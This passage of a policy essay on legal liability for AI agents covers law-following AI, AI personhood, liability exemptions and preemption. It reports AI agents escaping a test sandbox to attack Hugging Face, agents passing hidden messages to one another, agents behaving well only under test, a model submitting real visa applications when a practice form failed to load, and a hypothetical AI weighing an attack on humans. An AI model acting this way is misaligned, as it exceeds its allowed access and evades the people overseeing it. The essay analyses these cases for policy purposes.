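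In one of the article's scenarios, a criminal gang's agent finds a teenager who has boasted online about a cryptocurrency profit and blackmails him for $90,000. In another, a president orders military agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey that order, and some probably would disobey. The threat of punishment might not deter the president, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that presidents are immune from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers. The agents' refusal could be the last safeguard, so O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government.

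Modern models can read the law itself, whereas earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time in one test. But the Hugging Face intrusion shows that understanding a rule does not guarantee compliance. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and hundreds of agents took part anyway.

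OpenAI might still have been able to run its test with a law-following agent. Hacking a computer with its owner's permission is legal, so the agent could have attempted all 898 tasks without leaving its sandbox. The technical difficulty is that developers would need to train agents to distinguish authorised from unauthorised hacking, whereas OpenAI had simply reduced its models' refusals to help with cyberattacks.

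### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law place duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. They argue that anything that can understand a law and adjust its behaviour could have many legal duties and few rights, just as young children have many rights and few duties. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

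*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) acknowledges that slavery is the obvious precedent for duties without rights, but rejects it as a model. It finds a less troubling precedent in Spanish law, which places duties on some bodies that have no legal personality. For example, an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax. But that tax can be paid from the property in the inheritance, whereas an AI agent owns nothing.

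The main practical benefit of giving agents duties would be to remove an obstacle to vicarious liability, which requires a wrong by the agent itself. If agents had a duty not to break into computers, a court could find that OpenAI's agents had breached it and make OpenAI pay. The proposal leaves developers and users liable, so a company could not escape liability by blaming its agent.

A legislature could get the same result more simply. A Rhode Island bill from 2025 would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to outsiders if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it. Victims could then recover damages without anyone deciding whether software can owe a duty.

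Both approaches must handle laws that depend on a state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could treat an agent as knowing whatever was in its instructions, or use its chain of thought as evidence of its intentions, though that record may be inaccurate. Legislatures could instead create separate offences for agents, with no requirement of knowledge or intent. An agent that obtained money by making a false statement would then break the rule even if it didn't "know" the statement was false. Because such a rule would also cover an agent that innocently quoted an old price, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

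### Enforcing obedience

Courts could enforce a law-following requirement after something goes wrong by treating the release or use of a henchman as careless in itself. A claimant would have to prove that the agent was not designed to follow the law, but would not have to identify a particular precaution the developer should have taken. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that a henchman tricked them into making.

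Lawsuits work poorly against governments, which are often immune. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) therefore proposes that officials verify that agents will obey the law before giving them government power. An agent would have to achieve a minimum score on a test. The longer article is more tentative about requiring approval for private companies' agents, because this could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

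An agent may behave well only while it is being tested, and a customer who has a model's weights could train its obedience away. To address these problems, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that computer chips could be designed not to run uncertified agents, or that certified agents could refuse to do business with uncertified ones. Either measure would give whoever issued the certificates a great deal of power.

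### Vague laws

Laws often use words like "reasonable", and lawyers disagree about what such laws require. An agent could try to predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore the chance that it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon, since none of these makes an act legal. But some questions, particularly about what a government may do, rarely reach a court.

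An agent also has to decide how much legal risk to take. If it refused everything with a 1% chance of being illegal, it would be nearly useless. How much risk is acceptable should depend on how serious the harm would be. An agent might reasonably accept a 20% chance that an advertisement breaks a labelling rule, but not a 20% chance that an attack on someone is murder. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents may sometimes have to take legal risks, but don't say how much.

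Mistakes could also spread quickly. If one judge's ruling changed what every law-following agent would do, an eccentric judge could disrupt a large part of the economy. The article suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Existing law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Large numbers of trading agents, for instance, might learn legal ways around rules meant to stop humans from manipulating markets, and a duty to follow the law would not prevent this.

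### Conflicting laws and unjust orders

An agent may work for a user in one country, run on servers in another and send data to a third. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order French companies to produce evidence even though a French statute made it a crime to hand it over. An agent told to send those documents would have to break one country's law or the other's. Following the stricter law would not help, because one law required what the other prohibited. At best, the agent could stop and ask its user, who would then decide and answer for the decision. Such conflicts are much rarer for fraud, murder and hacking, which almost every country forbids, and this is a good reason to start with basic laws of that kind. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey a broad range of laws, but they consider the core of criminal,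 constitutional and tort law much more important than niche rules.

Requiring agents to obey the law does not stop them from carrying out unjust orders that are legal. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required Americans to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and an agent that rigorously obeyed the law would have helped. The proposal does not demand perfect obedience, and the article accepts that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. It also allows agents to have moral limits of their own. The article prefers law to values chosen by developers because elected legislatures have more legitimacy than a few companies, but each moral exception lets those companies choose some of the values after all.

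Letting agents decline to act would avoid many of these cases, since laws forbid things more often than they require them. But it would not settle what a government agent should do when the president's lawyers declare an order legal. If the agent must accept their opinion, the president can get around the safeguard by appointing compliant lawyers. If it can reject their opinion, software can overrule an elected government. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this problem but do not resolve it.

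### Electronic persons and companies

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and the Commission did not adopt the idea. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

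Supporters of AI personhood often compare AI systems to companies, which have no body or consciousness but can own property and pay damages. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces corporate personhood to a commentary of about 1250 in which Pope Innocent IV treated monasteries as fictional persons.

Companies obey the law largely because people run them. Directors breach their own duties if they deliberately make a company break the law, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps offending. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) concedes that fines and lawsuits influence companies through humans who fear prison or angry shareholders. It replies that an AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could deter it by threatening to take those resources away. That is plausible for an agent with lasting goals, but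 the article acknowledges that nobody yet knows when legal incentives would influence an AI system's behaviour.

### Salib and Goldstein's argument for economic rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that giving AI systems some rights would make humans safer. It concerns future systems that are powerful enough to threaten humanity and have different goals from ours. Without rights, such a system has little to lose by attacking humans, and humans have good reason to shut it down first.

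They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. The numbers below are illustrative. The first in each pair is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI system's.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

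If the AI system holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans therefore attack in either case, and so does the AI system, so each side gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

A legal right not to be harmed would not help AI systems much, because humans could violate it whenever an attack looked worthwhile. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, describes a peace based on it as extremely fragile. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for torts. An AI system could then sell its work, keep what it earned and recover its losses if somebody robbed it. Humans and AI systems would both gain from this trade, and would lose those gains if they went to war.

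Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to the AI system, and there is a 90% chance each year that it will continue into the next. Its expected value is

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100.

An attack that would gain the system 60 and end all trade is then a bad choice. If the chance of trade continuing falls to 80%, the expected value of trade is only 50, and the attack becomes worthwhile. Humans have to make the same calculation, so both sides must expect the arrangement to last.

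The argument is weakest for the most dangerous systems. If a system becomes strong enough to gain 200 by seizing everything, trade worth 100 will not restrain it. Property rights could help it reach that point sooner by letting it buy more computing power. AI Frontiers mentions the risk that AI systems would use legal rights to accumulate wealth and political power, but notes that a sufficiently powerful system might do this without such rights. Trade also requires humans to keep producing something the system wants. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the system might still prefer to take the land and energy that humans use.

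An agent that owns no property might still have a good reputation to lose. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the law professor Wulf Kaal argues that this risk can discourage misconduct under certain conditions. An agent might also accept a temporary pause if it could keep its record and resume work afterwards. An indefinite pause weakens that incentive and can reverse it. These incentives could work for an agent that does business under one identity for years, but would do little to deter one that exists only for a single test.

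### Deciding which agent to punish

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, many of them copies of the same model. If each running copy were a legal person, Hugging Face would have about 700 defendants to sue, none with any money, and punishing one might not deter the next copy. If the whole model were the person, a penalty for what it did in OpenAI's test could disrupt innocent customers using the same model for accounting. Hoel and Aguirre argue that current systems are even less suited to human-style personhood because they are swarm-like.

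Copying also makes political rights dangerous, because a company that could create a million AI voters overnight could decide an election. This danger doesn't arise with a narrow legal status that only lets victims sue the AI, and AI Frontiers suggests banning AI voting specifically rather than every kind of personhood.

### Capital, insurance and the humans behind the agent

An agent without assets is judgment-proof, and making it a legal person could also protect its owner's assets. A legislature could require every AI person to hold a minimum amount of capital. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), the economist Claudio Zucca argues that owners could defeat this rule by dividing their business among many small entities, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create.

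Suppose a company with $50 million runs 50 agents, and one of them causes a $20 million loss, which the company can pay in full. If the company had first turned each agent into a separate legal person with the required $1 million, the victim could collect only $1 million and couldn't reach the other $49 million. If all 50 agents used the same faulty model and failed together, each causing a $20 million loss, the losses would total $1 billion, with only $50 million available to pay them. Zucca therefore thinks the developer's incentives matter most, although under current rules the developer pays for only a small part of the harm its model's defects cause.

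Compulsory insurance is a better answer to the problem of small entities, because an insurer could pay the whole $20 million. The insurer would still have trouble if one fault made thousands of agents fail at once. But insurance doesn't require treating an agent as a legal person. Many countries make drivers insure their cars without treating a car as a person, and a legislature could make deployers insure their agents the same way.

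A further objection is that responsibility would move away from the people who designed the agent and decided how to use it. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, responds in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* that one legal person can own another, and that liability can sometimes pass up to the owner. She says this would depend on whether the owner had kept the entity properly separate and whether the entity had acted as the owner expected. This offers some protection against sham entities, but the second condition would favour a developer whose agent did something unexpected, which is when a victim is most likely to need the developer's money.

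The law could avoid this by making the agent liable in addition to the developer, as an employee is liable in addition to an employer. But if the developer still has to pay in full, victims gain little from also being able to sue the agent. Personhood would help victims mainly if agents had substantial wealth of their own or acted so independently that no human or company was legally responsible. The second situation may become more common, but the Hugging Face intrusion was not an example, because OpenAI was running its own agents.

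### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denied personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Its supporters were mainly worried about nature and animals gaining rights. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

In April 2026, Tennessee became the fourth state to deny AI legal personhood. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* shows that the state's code now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from its definition of "person". The sponsors had cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

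Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to deny AI systems personhood since 2022, by AI Frontiers' count. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". Missouri's *SB 859* defines an AI system's "owner" broadly enough to cover both developers and deployers. Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law that would bar anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

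These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights or duties to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own. They also don't exempt anyone from liability. If a Tennessee statute forbids any "person" to break into a computer, it still applies to a company that uses an agent to do so.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that the laws close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal a statute or make an exception to it. The criticism is more convincing against the bills that declare AI systems incapable of consciousness, because whether they can be conscious is a scientific question that a vote cannot settle. A legislature can decide who should pay for an agent's mistakes without answering that question.

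A ban on AI personhood may also leave a loophole. AI Frontiers notes that existing bans do not address whether an AI agent can run a company, which is already a legal person. According to Hoel and Aguirre, Delaware is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run entirely on its own. The agent could control property and make contracts through the company without being a legal person itself. Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require human control over AI systems, a register of these systems, and records of their decisions that a court can read. These rules would matter more to someone the agent harms than whether the agent is a legal person, because they would help identify a human to hold responsible.

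## Exemptions, and lawsuits in place of regulation

Lawmakers can exempt AI companies from liability in several ways, some of which cost victims far more than others. Suppose an agent wipes a private clinic's records, and the clinic spends $5 million restoring them. Without an exemption, the clinic could recover the whole sum from the developer.

| Exemption | How it works | What the clinic gets |
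|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | Nobody can sue the developer for this kind of harm | Nothing |
| Cap on damages | The developer pays no more than a fixed sum, here $1 million | $1 million |
| Safe harbour | A developer that meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety report, is not liable | Nothing if the developer met the conditions, $5 million if it did not |
| Temporary waiver | A regulator lets the developer skip a rule, such as a required test, for a set period | $5 million, unless the waiver also blocks lawsuits |
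| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state law that the clinic relies on | Whatever federal law provides, which may be nothing |

One bill can combine several of these. For example, Congress could preempt every state-law claim against developers and put a federal safe harbour in their place.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main reason people can rarely sue a social media company over what its users post. Schneier explains that the law historically distinguished carriers from publishers. A phone company, as a carrier, was not liable for what people said over its lines, while a newspaper was liable for what it chose to print. Online forums didn't fit either category well. In 1991 a federal court refused to hold CompuServe liable for a defamatory item on a forum it did not screen. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because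 it did screen its forums. A company could therefore reduce its liability by leaving offensive posts alone.

Congress responded by barring anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, which he said was slow to remove the posts. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though it knew about the posts. Zeran could still have sued whoever wrote them, but he never found out who that was.

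Congress attached almost no conditions to the immunity. A platform keeps it without having to moderate content, carry insurance or identify the user responsible. The platform can still face federal criminal charges, intellectual property claims and, since 2018, some claims over sex trafficking.

Section 230 probably gives AI developers little protection, because it covers only information provided by someone else, and a chatbot generates its own text. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Hawley told Sam Altman that section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified that nobody yet knew. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The uncertainty matters less for agents than for chatbots, because breaking into a server is not publishing, so a developer would need a new law to get immunity for a break-in.

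### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Insurers in the 1950s would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies were reluctant to build reactors that could bankrupt them. Congress capped liability at $560 million and promised up to $500 million of that from the government. In return, it required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance that was available.

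The industry now provides most of the money. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

In exchange for a guaranteed fund, victims give up any claim against the industry above that total, although the act commits Congress to consider further compensation. After a serious accident, operators must give up several of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The same fund pays whether the operator or one of its suppliers was at fault. Operators must also hold a federal licence and follow detailed safety rules. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because it considered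 a guaranteed fund a reasonable substitute for an uncertain lawsuit.

The cap could still leave victims far short of full compensation. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima accident would cost more than $100 billion, several times the size of the American fund.

A similar scheme for AI would have far fewer companies contributing. If six leading laboratories each promised $158 million, they would raise less than $1 billion. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to promise about $2.7 billion. Some could afford that, and the scheme might be a good bargain for victims of a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible. A cap on liability without the fund, the insurance or the safety rules would limit what victims could recover and give them nothing in exchange.

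### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the bill passed the House by 215 votes to 214. The ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, except those imposing criminal penalties. It also covered civil liability rules written for AI, but not general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so Hugging Face could still have sued for negligence. California probably could not have enforced section 1714.46, a later statute that stops defendants from blaming their AI.

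Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported the ban. He argued that dozens of different state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers, who cannot afford as many lawyers. He also thought it was too early to rely on tort law because society had not yet settled what to expect of AI. In his view, judges and state officials also lacked the technical knowledge to apply liability consistently.

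*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A legislature has to agree roughly how dangerous AI is before it can require a safety measure, and experts are far from agreeing. Liability doesn't require that agreement. A developer that thinks its agents are harmless can release them, and it will pay damages if it is wrong. Weil also argues that people who aren't customers need protection most. Unhappy customers can switch to another agent, but a stranger whose identity an agent has stolen can't put that kind of pressure on the developer.

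Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. A negligence claim against the developer might fail because no known precaution would have prevented the thefts. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which would hold developers strictly liable for an agent's conduct if it would be wrongful in a human. Victims would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. A jury could infer the agent's state of mind from its conduct, as it would a human's, unless the developer showed otherwise.

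Weil answers the concern about a patchwork of state laws by arguing that the basic rules of negligence are already similar across the country. He adds that strict liability avoids the problem entirely, because it gives companies no list of requirements that could vary from state to state. That is true of safety requirements, but states could still disagree about whether financial losses count, which defences are available and when a jury can award punitive damages. A small developer would have to insure against the harshest of these rules, though businesses that sell cars and medicines nationwide have operated under such differences for decades.

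Frazier's doubts about judges are harder to dismiss. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether a developer trained its model properly, but Weil's own proposal for punitive damages would require far more difficult judgments, because juries would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The two agree on more than the debate suggests, since Weil accepts that federal liability rules might be better than state ones. He mainly objects that the moratorium would have removed state rules before Congress had written replacements. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

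### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), and Congress left the provision out. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had also asked whether such laws interfere with telecommunications. California and 23 other states replied that the commission has no authority over information services such as AI. Neither the order nor the inquiry displaced any state law by itself.

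In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan proposed a shorter ban. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the ban as covering state laws related to AI development. If that description is accurate, a state could probably still have regulated a bank that used an agent, but might not have been able to enforce its rules for the laboratory that built the agent.

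OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about five weeks later, and Congress has since become less interested in preemption. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious frontier AI bills under discussion in early December, including a revised one from Trahan. None would preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte worked on the original version of Trahan's bill but has not formally joined the new one. The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

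### Safe harbours and waivers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client and the AI makes a mistake. The developer would have to publish technical information about the model, explain its known limits and keep this documentation up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or dishonestly.

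If a hospital's diagnostic agent missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, even if the developer had trained the agent carelessly. This makes some sense when the documentation warned of the weakness, because Herbosch argues that people who know an agent's limits should take more care. It makes much less sense when the doctor could not have spotted the mistake. The bill would not have helped OpenAI in July, because no professional was serving a client.

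The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would let an AI company ask the White House science office to have a federal regulation waived or modified for two years. (A regulatory sandbox is a period in which a company may try something under relaxed rules. It is unrelated to the isolated computers in OpenAI's test.) The company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them, and could renew the waiver up to a total of ten years. The waivers would cover federal agencies' rules but not state tort law, so a victim could still sue for negligence but could no longer point to a breach of the waived rule.

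Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse on 3 January 2027. A narrower bill for financial companies has got further. The House Financial Services Committee advanced it on 13 May 2026, as Mass Insider (2026) reports. Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025) explains that an applicant would have to name the rules it wants waived and propose another way of complying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has strongly opposed a liability exemption for AI laboratories, called a time-limited sandbox for financial institutions a "very interesting option", according to FedScoop. The two views are consistent if the institutions remain liable to their customers while in the sandbox.

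A safe harbour can also protect organisations that report an attack. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force met on 12 November to discuss letting banks, energy firms and emergency services disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The protection would cover operators of critical infrastructure, not AI developers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that monitor their networks and exchange information about threats, but it expires in December 2026.

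How much victims lose under such a safe harbour depends on what it covers. Suppose an energy company reports that an agent got into its systems through a server the company had failed to update for two years. A narrow rule would stop customers from using the report as evidence, but would let them prove the company's carelessness with other evidence. A broad rule would excuse the carelessness itself. The narrow rule removes most of a company's reason to stay silent and preserves its reason to update its servers.

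### What the AI laboratories asked for

On 15 September 2026 Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI laboratories a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) quotes him as saying that the laboratories wanted to slow down in return for a liability waiver. He repeated the charge on CNBC the following week. *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle, 2026) reports his complaint that the laboratories were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield".

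The laboratories' own statements do not support this. Three days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the leading laboratories to slow down together. An agreement between competitors to release products more slowly could break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Wright (2026), *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). That waiver would let Anthropic and OpenAI discuss safety standards without risking an antitrust case, but it would not stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over a break-in.

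Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's plan, but OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company did not currently think an antitrust waiver was necessary.

Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption, which is a liability exemption only in the loose sense that companies that break antitrust law can owe damages. Bessent was talking about making companies "liable for what they build and generate", meaning liable for the harm their AI does. Hawley described the request more accurately on X as an antitrust exemption, and proposed instead to make the companies liable for what their bots do.

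There would be reasons to be wary of an antitrust waiver even if every company paid in full for the harm its agents caused. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when leading AI companies request one, and a former commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, warned of a cartel.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had come much closer to asking for what Bessent described when it supported Senate Bill 3444 in Illinois. The bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. This safe harbour would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Bessent therefore had grounds to criticise OpenAI's earlier lobbying, but not to say that the laboratories were offering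 a slowdown in exchange for immunity.

Under the Illinois bill, victims of an AI disaster might get nothing even if they could prove the developer was careless, whereas Price-Anderson lets victims of a nuclear disaster draw on a large fund without proving carelessness. The bill would also create a strange threshold, since a careless developer could be liable for injuring 99 people but not for injuring 100. Wright compares the bill to social media companies' use of section 230. The bill would require some published safety reports, but these would not compensate victims. As of early December, there were no reports that the state had enacted the bill.

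### The Bessent–Sacks position

Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them. A regulator has to choose precautions for everyone in advance, and big companies may persuade it to adopt rules that only they can afford. Bessent told the House committee that this kind of "regulatory capture" would stop innovation. Hawley raised the same worry in 2023, when he said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate.

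Regulatory capture is a real danger, but relying on lawsuits instead of regulation works only if existing law makes AI companies pay, and for rogue agents it often does not. Bessent called the Hugging Face intrusion the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", which is fair as a moral judgment, but Hugging Face might still recover little of what it spent.

The administration's opposition to state AI laws makes the position harder to defend. Most American liability law is state law, and both LASST and the California Attorney General are suing OpenAI under it. A government that relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe should want those laws strong. Yet Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. That recommendation would not have protected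 OpenAI in July, because its agents were not under anyone else's control, but it would protect a developer that carelessly gave a fraudster the means to steal from thousands of people.

### Shavell's four conditions

Besides making the case for strict liability, the economist Steven Shavell studied when liability works better than regulation. In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), he identified four considerations: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they can avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

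Suppose two companies use AI agents, and a monitor would cost each of them $2 million a year. The first company's agents can move money between bank accounts, and monitoring them would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. The second company's agents only summarise documents, and monitoring them would prevent $500,000. If both companies are liable for all the harm they cause, only the first will buy a monitor, and society gains $8 million a year. If a regulator cannot tell the companies apart and makes both buy monitors, this prevents $10.5 million of harm at a cost of $4 million, a gain of $6.5 million. Liability produces the larger gain because each company acts on what it knows about its own agents.

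Now suppose that victims recover only a tenth of their losses, because most never find out who harmed them. A monitor would save the first company only $1 million a year in damages, so the company no longer buys one. Liability then achieves nothing, and the regulator's crude rule is $6.5 million better.

#### Who knows more

Developers generally know more about their agents than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. No regulator could have known in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another in a package store. But OpenAI's leaders did not understand what those messages meant, so a company may fail to use the knowledge it has.

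Each laboratory also knows more about its own failures than anyone else does. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a shared factual record would make harm from AI easier to deal with. An agency that received reports from every laboratory could notice that agents were escaping in the same way at several of them, and warn the others. This is a better argument for compulsory reporting than for letting officials decide how to train a model.

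#### Whether the company can pay

OpenAI could easily pay for Hugging Face's repairs, but the threat of damages is too weak a deterrent when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. Regulators can require precautions against such a catastrophe that the company would not choose for itself. Ordinary accidents and catastrophes may therefore need different treatment, even when the same model causes both.

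#### Whether it can escape suit

A company can avoid paying damages if its victims do not know who harmed them, have each lost too little to hire a lawyer, or would rather not sue. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Constantin reports that AI companies disclosed a series of similar breakouts after July, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

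Even now that it knows, Hugging Face has not sued, although LASST and California have. It has not explained why. One possible reason is that it hosts models for the AI industry and has OpenAI as a customer. Another is that it might spend years in court over losses that the law may not compensate. California can sue without the victim's cooperation, but a public official who punishes a company on everyone's behalf is already doing part of a regulator's job.

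Some dangerous failures leave nobody with a reason to sue. Hoefer describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. There was little harm for a court to compensate, but the model had moved from a test to a live system, as OpenAI's agents did. A regulator could require Anthropic to fix the problem before it led to something worse.

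#### What each system costs

Regulators have to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones, whereas courts act only after something has gone wrong. This favours liability when accidents are rare. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Researchers at RAND found in 2005 that people harmed by asbestos had received only about 42 cents of every dollar that defendants and insurers spent on litigation.

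A small agency could examine the handful of laboratories that build the most capable models, but not the millions of businesses that may use agents to answer customers or pay invoices. Shavell's considerations therefore favour regulating the leading developers, particularly their tests and precautions against catastrophe, and relying mainly on liability for deployers. Developers should still be liable, because no regulator will anticipate every risk. Shavell concluded that for many risks neither regulation nor liability was enough alone.

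### Marcus's reply

Marcus reached a similar conclusion without relying on economics. On 17 September he agreed with Hawley that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objected to treating liability as an argument against regulation. He was responding to an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale, which Sacks had shared. Marcus called the choice between liability and regulation a false dichotomy and pointed to aviation, where an aircraft must meet safety rules before it carries passengers and the airline can still be sued after a crash. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added the examples of cars, medicines and financial services, which all combine government standards with independent checks, accident investigations and liability.

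He had made the same case to Hawley at the 2023 hearing. Hawley suggested giving everyone harmed by AI a federal right to sue, and Altman asked, "can't people sue us?" Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. When Hawley asked whether he really thought courts were slower than Congress, Marcus replied that in some ways they were.

Hawley had a point, since more than three years later Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, while courts have at least begun to hear cases. He also said that the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour long before a verdict. But the threat works only if the company thinks it might lose, and gaps in the law give AI developers good reason to hope they won't. Marcus notes that Hawley has since come to support both regulation and liability.

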